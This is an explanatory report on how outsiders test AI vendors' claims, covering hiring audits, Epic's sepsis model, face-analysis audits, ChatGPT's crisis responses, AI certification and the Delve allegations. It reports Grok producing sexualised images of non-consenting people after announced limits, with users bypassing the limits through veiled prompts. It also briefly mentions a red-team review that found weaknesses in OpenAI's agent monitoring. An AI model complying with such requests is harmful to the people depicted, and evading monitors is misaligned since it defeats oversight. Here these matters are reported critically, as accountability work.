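The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. For example, it promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking of them, and more technical help with reviewing audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found, although it might look at some.

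Sources disagree about whether the department could do more under the existing law. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the department may act without a complaint but rarely does.

The department's enforcement became much more aggressive in 2026, under a new mayor and commissioner, but apparently not for hiring software. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, told the City Council in May that the department had secured nearly $10 million for New Yorkers in the mayor's first 100 days. Levine listed cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchises and employment agencies, among others, but none under Local Law 144.

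Enforcement could increase, since the department's budget now allows for 561 staff, more than ever before. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) named decisions by algorithms as one of the department's priorities and advised companies to list the hiring tools they use. Law firms benefit when companies worry about enforcement, so their forecasts deserve some caution. The city does not appear to have announced any fine under Local Law 144 in 2026.

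### Did hiring become fairer?

None of these studies compared hiring before and after the law. Wright and colleagues argue that null compliance makes it impossible to know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or had no effect, because nobody knows which employers use covered tools. Changes in audit results don't show the law's effect either. If an employer's impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.85 between two reports, the software may have become fairer, the auditor may have used data from different jobs, or the vendor may have replaced the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from both 2023 and 2024 in only 13 cases, and often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed.

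The law's defenders can also point to the public record it created. By late 2024, anyone willing to search could find audits of tools from 22 vendors, many with figures that employers would probably have preferred to keep private. Without the published material, the Comptroller could not have checked the city's work on 32 companies, and researchers could not have shown that the audits had serious faults.

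Some employers erased old audits by posting each new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a central public register before using a tool, and keep earlier versions available. The register would also reduce null compliance if the law required employers that claim an exemption to register the claim and give their reasons.

Second, the law brought paying customers to the new business of auditing hiring software. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, three of which had produced more than half of the reports. Some of these firms have since proposed better methods, and experienced auditors would be useful to any city that wrote a stronger law. But auditors can sell weak audits as easily as good ones, so the market's growth isn't evidence that applicants are better off.

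Researchers could still test whether the law has helped. The pymetrics data ended in December 2022, about six months before enforcement began. If a vendor shared similar records up to 2025, researchers could compare jobs in New York with jobs in other cities that used the same vendor. If the share of jobs with a low ratio for Black applicants fell from 11% to 6% in New York but stayed at 11% elsewhere, that would be good evidence that the law had helped. But if the law had led the vendor to improve its software for all its customers, the figures would fall everywhere and the comparison would miss the benefit.

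Another approach is to send employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in details suggesting race or sex, and count the replies. This would also cover employers that dropped their software and went back to human recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, so experiments on this scale are feasible.

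New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) calls for a study and a public report on how these tools affect employees. Comparing selection rates for individual jobs before and after July 2023 could show whether the audits changed which applicants were selected. A survey of employers' opinions would add little.

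## Vendor claims checked against products in use

Outsiders can check a vendor's claim by measuring the released product and comparing the result with the vendor's figure. Employers in New York could pay for an audit and then withhold it, but a vendor has little control over a hospital that checks its own records or a reporter with an ordinary account. These outsiders also test the version that customers get.

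Outside researchers may get a different figure from the vendor's because they studied different people, chose different settings or defined success differently, so a gap doesn't prove that the vendor exaggerated. All three possibilities came up when researchers checked a tool that warns hospitals about sepsis.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. More than half of American hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. The model calculates a new risk score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert.

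Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Their main measure was the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

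With the alert threshold set at 6, the model would have flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of them all. Doctors were already treating most of the patients it caught. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

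Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. If a doctor orders antibiotics at noon and the patient's score jumps at 12:15, the doctor has learned nothing new, so the Michigan team left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients.

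Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable only for a team that wants to check many patients. It also presented the 183 patients as a benefit, since doctors might otherwise have missed them.

Epic's complaint about the threshold is weak. The researchers chose one within the range Epic recommends, and a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms only by missing even more cases. It also wouldn't have changed the AUC, because the AUC covers every possible threshold. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger. Finding them in less than a year could have saved lives, if staff were still paying attention to the alerts after dozens of false ones.

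Results from other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Epic's figures were therefore realistic for some hospitals but far too high for others. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled three studies of the sepsis model and got an AUC of 0.65. The same review found a much smaller gap for Epic's model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions, with a pooled AUC of 0.70 against the company's 0.73.

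### The second version

In November 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems while the old version ran silently in the background. Singh and Andrew Wong worked on both this study and the 2021 one.

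| Version and place | AUC reported by Epic | AUC found by outsiders | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Version 1, four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Version 2, the same four systems | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |

In the last two rows, the researchers set each threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. This time the vendor's claim held up. The researchers got Epic's figures for the new version in a video call with the company, so a hospital choosing between the versions might not have known them.

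Even so, at least 74% of the patients flagged by the new version didn't have sepsis. Staff who responded to every alert would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each patient they found who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

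The 60% excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, when Epic advises against relying on scores if a blood count isn't available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would cut the share of cases caught there from 60% to 42%, although doctors had probably noticed many of them without help.

As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original version, while 95 used version 2.

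These accuracy figures don't show whether fewer patients died. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. The new version typically flagged the cases it caught between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising them, so it could save lives if staff acted on the alerts, but Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths. The study also counted sepsis only in patients who eventually received tests and antibiotics, so it missed patients whose sepsis went untreated.

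Randomised trials could settle the question, and hospitals can run them. Yasir Tarabichi led a trial, published in 2022, of a sepsis warning system meant to get antibiotics to emergency department patients sooner.

### Companies named in a public audit

Epic's second version fixed several faults that outsiders had criticised in the first, but the company might have fixed them anyway. A study of face-analysis software comes closer to showing that an audit changed a product.

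After some commercial systems failed to detect her face, Joy Buolamwini audited such products with Timnit Gebru. Their study, Gender Shades, measured how often software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++ misjudged whether a face was a man's or a woman's. They published the results under the companies' names. The software did worst on women with darker skin.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos. All three of the original companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate for the same group was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%.

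Before-and-after results like these are rare for AI audits because researchers need an old score, access to the new product and a way to repeat the test. New York's audit reports often didn't make clear whether an employer was still using the same tool. In this case, anyone could send photographs to the companies' services, so the researchers didn't need permission or private records.

The comparison between the two groups of companies is weaker than it looks because the first audit didn't include Amazon or Kairos. They may have been improving just as quickly from a worse starting point. The companies named in the first audit may also have been working on their updates before it, at a time when face analysis was improving generally. And since the second audit used the same photographs as the first, a company could have tuned its software to them without improving as much on other faces.

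Still, soon after the bad publicity, all three companies improved most for the group that the audit had highlighted. That group also had the most room for improvement, but the audit probably caused some of the gain. Testing all five companies at the start would have made the evidence much stronger. Even then, it would have shown only that accuracy improved, not that harm fell, because a shop could use more accurate software to track customers who object to being tracked.

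A company can also invite outsiders to review its systems. OpenAI did this in July 2026, for a three-week review of how it monitors its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the review found weaknesses but did not assess changes already in progress. A week after that report was published, OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it had widened its monitoring, though some of that work may have begun before the review.

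### ChatGPT and people in distress

Outsiders can't easily measure how a chatbot treats people in a crisis, because the conversations are private and only the vendor has them all. The most detailed figures for ChatGPT therefore come from OpenAI, whose *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports how often an updated GPT-5's responses fell short of the company's own guidelines. The table shows the reduction on three measures. The figures for the automated tests are calculated from OpenAI's published scores.

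| Subject | Real conversations, compared with GPT-5 in August 2025 | Automated tests, compared with the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with the older GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 89% | 39% (677 responses) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% (630 responses) |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 80% | 94% | 42% (507 responses) |

Each automated test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The clinicians saw the smallest improvement for all three subjects. They compared the update with a different model, which may explain part of the difference. But OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned to follow the guidelines better than it learned to satisfy a psychiatrist. The clinicians' ratings are also imprecise, since the clinicians agreed with one another only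 71% to 77% of the time.

The figures for real conversations are closest to what users experience, but OpenAI didn't publish the original failure rate, so nobody outside the company can tell how many bad responses remain. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a tenth of those people had been getting a bad response, a 65% reduction would cut their number from 150 to about 53. If half had, it would cut the number from 750 to about 260.

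The other gap is the lack of information on what happened to the users afterwards. A person may read a well-judged message that includes a crisis number and not call the number. OpenAI could ask a sample of users some weeks later whether they had sought help, but many would not reply, and those in the worst state might be the least likely to respond.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates in its tests don't represent average use, because the company chose cases its models handled badly. Testing on such cases is a sensible way to find faults, but it means a parent can't treat a score of 91% as the chance that ChatGPT will respond well to their child.

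Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes what OpenAI planned to do over the following 120 days: strengthen protections for teens, let people add trusted contacts, and send some conversations showing acute distress to a model that follows safety guidelines more consistently. The article is evidence only of OpenAI's intentions, so outsiders need to test the resulting protections separately. Researchers could open accounts with different stated ages, hold the same long conversations on each, and record the answers and whether anyone contacted the trusted person. They would also need accounts on which a teenager claims to be an adult, since a safeguard that relies on users' stated ages will miss many of the teenagers it is meant to protect.

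### Grok's image limits

Reporters can test an image generator much more easily, because they can see at once whether it did what they asked. In January 2026 users of the social network X were asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. On January 14 the company announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

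Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine journalists then tested the Grok chatbot. They submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another, told Grok that the people shown had not consented, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters story, gives the results.

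| Dates in January 2026 | Prompts | Sexualised images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27–28 | 43 | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters told Grok that the person was especially vulnerable. One reporter asked for a picture that would embarrass a colleague and told Grok that the colleague had been abused as a child, and Grok made two pictures. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, so developers can clearly make chatbots refuse them.

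With so few prompts, the drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. The reporters also had no results from before the announcement, so they couldn't measure how much difference the new limits made. Even so, the small sample was enough to show that the chatbot still often produced such images.

Reuters found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing as many of the images. xAI's statement about that account could therefore be broadly accurate even though the chatbot remained open to the same abuse. Customers told that a vendor has "blocked" something should ask which versions of the product the block covers.

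Other checks used content that people had already made. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in most of the Grok content it analysed from mid-January. This finding is harder to interpret than the Reuters test because Grok offered a "spicy" mode for adult content, and a sexual image of an invented person isn't the abuse xAI had promised to stop.

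The problem persisted in June, when IBTimes UK published *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, summarises a WIRED investigation that found dozens of such images and videos. Users had learned to get around the limits with veiled descriptions. Some of the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it, which protected the women shown but did little for anyone whose images the journalists hadn't found. Canada's privacy commissioner had also said there was no evidence yet that the new limits worked.

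### From failure rates to total harm

A field check can show that a product fails, how often it fails on certain cases, and whether a competitor does better. It can't show how much harm the product causes overall, because that also depends on how many people use it and what they do with it.

Suppose an image generator grants 80% of abusive requests in January and 20% in June. A reporter who tested it in both months would see a large improvement. But if the number of abusive requests rose from 100,000 a month to 400,000, the generator would produce 80,000 abusive images in each month. The number of abusive images can also fall while the failure rate stays the same, if users stop asking for them.

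Estimating how many sexualised images Grok makes requires a sample of what users produce. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, used such a sample to estimate that Grok had made about three million in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Repeating the estimate with the same method after the new limits would measure their overall effect better than another 50 prompts from reporters. It would still miss images made by people who had moved to other software.

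The sepsis research has the same problem on a larger scale. Version 2 of Epic's model was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025, but the 2026 study covered four health systems, all of which had first tuned the model to their own patients. Hospitals that skipped this step may get worse predictions, and hospitals with too few nurses may ignore good ones. A national estimate of lives saved would have to include both kinds of hospital.

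An estimate of Grok's total output counts every image equally, so even an accurate estimate would not measure harm. A fake picture that a colleague passes around the office may do its subject more damage than a thousand pictures that nobody else sees.

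## What AI certificates attest, and the Delve case

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor examined how a company manages its AI. The auditor didn't have to test the AI itself. ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023, is a *management system standard*, which covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how safe its products are. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, notes that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable or high risk to context, contracts or the law.

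### From scope to certificate

To get certified, a hypothetical company that sells a chatbot for parents of sick children would first decide which of its activities and AI systems the management system will cover. It could include the chatbot and leave out the software that screens its job applicants. A buyer who sees only the word "certified" can't tell which products the certificate covers.

Staff then assess the risks by listing what could go wrong, such as the chatbot telling a parent to wait when a baby needs an ambulance, and deciding what to do about each. According to Dhiman, the company must also carry out an impact assessment if a system could have a large effect on individuals, groups or society. The impact assessment covers the effects on the parents and children, whereas a risk assessment may focus on lawsuits and lost customers.

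Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, says that their subjects include policies, impact assessments, data management and the life cycle of an AI system. Sigman is a manager at Schellman, which sells certification audits. A company seeking certification goes through the list and writes a *Statement of Applicability*, which records which controls apply, which don't, and the reason for each exclusion.

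The auditor works from this statement, but the certificate doesn't show which controls the statement excludes. Suppose the chatbot company excludes a control on suppliers because it trained its own model. If it later switches to another developer's model, that reason no longer applies, but a buyer who has never seen the statement won't know to ask about the exclusion.

Some vendors sell software that drafts the statement. *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), by the small consultancy Tesseract Academy, examines the free table that NIST, the American standards agency, publishes to match its AI risk framework to ISO/IEC 42001. None of the table's 281 references leads to an Annex A control. They lead to the standard's main clauses or to the guidance in Annex B, and the table uses the final draft of the standard instead of the published edition. Annex B follows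 the numbering of Annex A, so software can usually find the matching control, but a buyer should ask the vendor how its software does this.

The outside audit has two stages. Stage 1 takes a day or two, and auditors mainly check whether the company's policies and documents are ready for a full audit. Stage 2 typically takes one to three weeks. Auditors interview staff, watch the processes at work and collect evidence that the controls operate. The company has to deal with any violations they find before it gets the certificate, so the certificate doesn't show whether they found one problem or 30.

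A certificate lasts three years. Sigman describes shorter surveillance audits in the second and third years, which cover the main operating requirements and a sample of the Annex A controls, and then a full audit for renewal. If the auditor checked 12 controls in the first surveillance audit and a different 12 in the second, the other 14 of the 38 would go without an outside check until renewal.

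A vendor that replaced its model every ten weeks, about the time Anthropic took to go from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, would use some 15 models during one three-year certificate. The certificate would remain valid because it never depended on a particular model, but a buyer in the third year may be using a model that didn't exist when the auditors last spent more than a few days at the company.

### A certified company with a dangerous chatbot

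Suppose the company tests its chatbot every month on 500 emergency scenarios written by doctors, and has decided that the chatbot may miss up to 5% of them. The chatbot misses 4%. Staff record the result and a named manager signs it. The auditor reads the records, interviews the manager and finds that the process works as the company described.

However, none of the 500 cases involves a baby under three months old, so nobody at the company knows that the chatbot misses 30% of emergencies in babies that young. If parents ask about 10,000 emergencies a year, 1,000 of them involving young babies, the chatbot misses 300 of those and 360 of the rest. Its true failure rate is 6.6%, which is above the company's own limit.

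A good auditor might notice that the test omits babies, although the impact assessment mentions them. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum failure rate for a medical chatbot, so the company could add babies to its test, find the 6.6% failure rate, raise its own limit to 7% and record its reasons. An auditor could still challenge those reasons, and a medical regulator might forbid the product.

A company may also discover the fault through its management system. If a parent complains that the chatbot dismissed a newborn's fever, a company with a working system sends the complaint to someone who can change the test and fix the product. Without such a system, the complaint may sit in a customer service inbox. A buyer can get some idea of whether a company's system works by asking about the last few complaints of dangerous advice and what the company changed after each.

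### Who certifies the certifiers

A firm can issue certificates without accreditation. To get accredited, it has to satisfy a national body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, which watches it carry out an audit, reviews its methods and its staff's skills, and repeats the process every year. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to be the first with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the final draft of the standard had officially come out, which left buyers confused about what an accredited certificate was.

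ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out what certifiers of AI management systems must demonstrate to be accredited, came out about 19 months after companies could first get certified. The table shows the order of events according to Tesseract Academy, which took its dates from published announcements.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001 |
| September 2024 | ANAB accredits its first certifier for the standard, Schellman |
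| December 2024 | The Dutch accreditation body, RvA, accredits the British certifier BSI |
| July 2025 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42006 |
| November 2025 | BSI announces that it is the first certifier UKAS has accredited for the standard |
| March 2026 | BSI announces accreditation by ANAB |

Accreditation bodies judged the earliest certifiers against older, more general requirements. They may have done excellent work, and Tesseract Academy doesn't suggest that any certifier behaved improperly. But a certificate from June 2025 can run until June 2028, so for some time buyers will see similar-looking certificates with different checks behind them. Even a more competent certifier audits the management system and doesn't test the chatbot, though ISO/IEC 42006 might make an auditor more likely to ask about the missing babies.

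Buyers may struggle to confirm any of this. Nine months after BSI's announcement, the consultancy Tesseract Academy searched more than 9,000 records in UKAS's public register and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001. That looks like a gap in the register's records and is no reason to doubt the accreditation. The main international database of certificates doesn't let users list them by certifier, so a buyer needs the certificate number to look anything up. Tesseract recommends asking a supplier for that number, the certifier's name, the date the certifier was accredited for this standard, and the Statement of Applicability. It sells checks on suppliers' AI claims, so it gains if buyers worry about them, but asking these questions is free.

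### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

American software companies more often show customers a SOC 2 report. For this report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing, confidentiality and privacy. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months. SOC 2 has no requirements specific to AI, although Sigman notes that a company can add AI controls to the examination.

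For the parents' chatbot, a SOC 2 report could show that former employees lose access to families' conversations. Removing that access protects families from a real harm, but even a report with no exceptions would not show whether the chatbot's advice is right.

AIUC-1, the standard under which the voice AI company ElevenLabs is certified, comes closer to testing the product because it adds technical tests of AI agents, which are repeated every quarter.

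| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages AI | A company's controls over its service and data | AI agents and the safeguards around them |
| Specific to AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Technical tests of the AI as part of the assessment | No | No | Yes |
| How often | Yearly checks, renewal after three years | Customers usually expect a report from the past year | New tests every quarter |

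Quarterly tests suit a product that changes quickly, though a vendor with a ten-week release cycle could still launch and replace a model between two tests. The value of the tests also depends on which cases the testers try. An agent test with no cases involving babies would miss the chatbot's fault, as the company's own test did.

In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which is responsible for SOC 2, partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the firm behind AIUC-1. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that they are offering a certification they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The partnership makes sense because accountants have long experience examining controls and AIUC has tests for agents.

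But business risk and harm to the public only partly overlap. If an agent gives a customer's money to a stranger, the company will probably have to repay it, so the loss counts as a business risk. If a chatbot slightly worsens the loneliness of 100,000 people, the company may never face a lawsuit. The offering is seven weeks old, too new for anyone to know whether it prevents either kind of harm.

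Unless AIUC pays insurance claims itself, its insurance business doesn't give it a strong reason to make its tests hard to pass. A firm that earns a commission on each policy while another insurer pays the claims may do better by certifying more agents. Buyers should therefore ask who pays the claims before they treat the insurance as evidence of quality.

### Do certified companies have fewer incidents?

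Nobody appears to have published a comparison of incident rates or insurance claims between companies with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 certificate. Researchers have studied older management standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality, but the AI certificates are only a few years old. Sigman lists stakeholders' trust, better risk management and a competitive advantage among the benefits of certification. Trust and competitive advantage are benefits to the company, and Sigman offers no measurements of the improvement in risk management.

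A study of whether certification reduces incidents would be hard to run, because researchers can't easily get a complete list of certified companies and would need a large sample. If 5% of uncertified AI vendors had a serious incident each year and certification halved that rate, the study would need about 900 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If certification cut the rate by a fifth, the study would need about 6,700 in each group. These figures don't account for selection bias, which could arise because companies choose whether to get certified.

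Insurers are in the best position to collect such data. They know which customers hold a certificate, and customers must report an incident to get paid for it. AIUC or its partners could publish the number of claims per 100 insured agents alongside the agents' test results. If agents with better results led to fewer claims at companies of similar size in similar businesses, that would be the first good evidence that the tests measure something that matters outside the laboratory. Insurers may prefer to keep the figures private because they use them to set prices.

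If the allegations against one security certification business are true, a company's certificate can badly misrepresent its controls.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies get SOC 2 reports and certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. Neither is an AI certificate, but Delve advertised its product as AI-driven, and its customers included AI companies. The process also resembles AI certification, because the client prepares evidence with a vendor's help and an auditor then decides whether it is sufficient.

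In a proper SOC 2 examination, the auditor designs the tests, examines the evidence and reaches the conclusions independently. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients alleged in a post titled *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that Delve wrote the test procedures and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms then signed the reports.

DeepDelver's most useful evidence is an account of being a Delve customer. Delve first asked for $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then came down to $6,000 with ISO/IEC 27001 included when it realised the client might go to a competitor. The client could publish a "trust page" listing its security measures before doing any work. The software came with ready-made board minutes, three security incidents for a simulation and ten default risks, all of which the client could accept with a click. Delve's staff allegedly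 said that no customer had ever failed an audit.

The writer admits that the client knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them, and that the trust page helped it close deals. These admissions are more believable because they embarrass the client, and they also mean that the client wasn't simply a victim. The client's own customers, who had no part in choosing Delve, were the most likely to have been misled.

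If the account is accurate, these certificates couldn't have distinguished careful companies from careless ones, because both would have paid the same $6,000 and clicked the same buttons. The process might even have been harder for a careful company, which would have had to replace the ready-made documents with true ones.

The allegation that attracted the most attention was that different clients' audit reports were largely the same. In December 2025, Delve's clients received an anonymous email with a link to a spreadsheet of leaked audit reports. jcmunera, a blogger who summarised the investigation, writes that DeepDelver compared 494 SOC 2 reports and found that 99.8% of their content was similar, including the same grammatical mistakes. Reports for different clients also contained the same apparently random test values, such as "sdf".

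The 99.8% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because auditors reuse standard wording and hundreds of young software companies on the same cloud services may well have almost the same controls. The repeated random typing is harder to explain if auditors examined each company separately, since it suggests that someone copied the results as well as the descriptions. An independent expert could settle whether the auditors did the work by comparing their working papers for, say, 30 of the clients. If they did, the papers would contain 30 different sets of screenshots, interviews and samples.

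### Delve's denial and apology

Delve denied the accusations. After the December email, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, acknowledged the leak but told clients there was "no impact to the validity of your audit report", according to Inc. After DeepDelver's post, the company said it was a software platform and that independent auditors issued the reports. "We have never signed an audit report," it said in a statement reported by Infinity Compliance. It also compared itself to tax preparation software.

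The comparison to tax software is fair if the auditors did their own checks. Tax software fills in a taxpayer's return, and nobody expects it to be independent. But DeepDelver accuses Delve of writing auditors' findings for them, which would be roughly like tax software writing the tax inspector's findings.

In a later, more apologetic statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered all active customers free new audits and security tests. It also said it was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, halting any automation that interacted with audits, and making clear that its templates for policies, board meetings and risk assessments were only starting points.

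By making these promises, Delve conceded some of the facts behind the allegations: that it had templates for board meetings, that its automation had some contact with the audit process, and that at least some of the auditors in its network weren't good enough. The concessions did not extend to writing auditors' conclusions or meaning to deceive anyone. Kaushik maintained that the posts mixed fabricated claims with selective screenshots, that every compliance platform uses policy templates, and that the critics had ignored more than 600 automated tests.

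Kaushik also believes that the critic was an attacker who bought Delve's product under false pretences and stole its data. If so, Delve was the victim of a crime, and readers have more reason to suspect that someone selected the evidence to damage the company. But a stolen report can still be genuine, and how it leaked doesn't affect whether an auditor checked the client's laptops.

Infinity Compliance reports that Delve parted ways in early April with Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed it. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations, so the central allegation that auditors signed conclusions Delve had written for them remains unproven.

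The free audits could provide better evidence than either side has offered, but only if someone other than Delve chose the auditors and published the results. If new auditors examined 100 clients and found that 60 lacked a security measure the first report had described as working, buyers would have a rough estimate of how often the original auditors passed inadequate companies, which certifiers almost never publish. If they found this at only three clients, Delve's defence would look much stronger.

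Delve's clients may have legal problems whatever its intentions were. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be the ones liable.

American accounting firms are subject to *peer review*, in which other accountants examine a sample of their work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* covers new guidance for these reviewers, prompted by the growing volume of SOC 2 work. CertPro, a compliance firm, says that the AICPA encourages reviewers to look at several SOC 2 engagements when a firm does many of them, and to check how the firm uses templates and automation. This is a sensible change, because a reviewer may find nothing wrong with a copied report until they compare it with another.

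Buyers can also look up the firm that signed a supplier's SOC 2 report, which takes much less time than auditing the supplier. Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, matched 261 firms that issue these reports to their AICPA peer review records. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, another vendor of compliance software, which benefits when customers doubt the rest of the market.

### The LiteLLM malware

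Five days after DeepDelver's post appeared, attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free software package that lets developers connect their programs to AI models from many companies. TechCrunch reported that LiteLLM had obtained its security certificates through Delve. The evidence doesn't show that a worthless certificate led directly to harm, though it looked that way to some people.

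According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes on March 24, 2026. They searched users' computers for passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets, and sent what they found to the attackers. The research company FutureSearch was the first to report the problem to PyPI, the site that distributes the package, as it describes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

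The attackers probably got in through a security product. LiteLLM's founders explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that their automated release process ran Trivy, a program that scans software for weaknesses, which someone had tampered with. Three choices by LiteLLM made this worse. It downloaded Trivy without specifying a version, so it automatically got the tampered one. It also ran the scanner in the same environment as the rest of the release process, and kept long-lasting passwords for publishing new versions there, where the scanner could read them.

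A careful SOC 2 audit might not have prevented the attack. An auditor who looked closely at who and what could publish a release might have objected to the long-lasting passwords. But SOC 2 doesn't prescribe how a company must run a scanner, and many companies with thorough audits probably make the same mistakes. Dholakia and Jaff don't mention Delve in their account of the causes.

The coincidence also makes the connection look stronger than it is, because Delve had hundreds of clients and the press didn't cover those that had no incident in March. To find out whether poor audits left companies more exposed, researchers could take all the companies that ran the tampered version of Trivy and compare the share that had passwords stolen among those with a Delve report and among similar companies whose auditors had done their own tests.

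The incident did produce clear evidence for a different safeguard, which is to specify the exact release of every software component. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version, a Docker image, were unaffected because it does this and so never downloaded the malicious releases. The same practice would have stopped LiteLLM from downloading the bad copy of Trivy. Afterwards, LiteLLM specified exact versions for some of the tools in its release process, and began replacing its long-lasting passwords with temporary ones and separating its security scans from the publishing of releases. Customers can check several of these changes in the public code.

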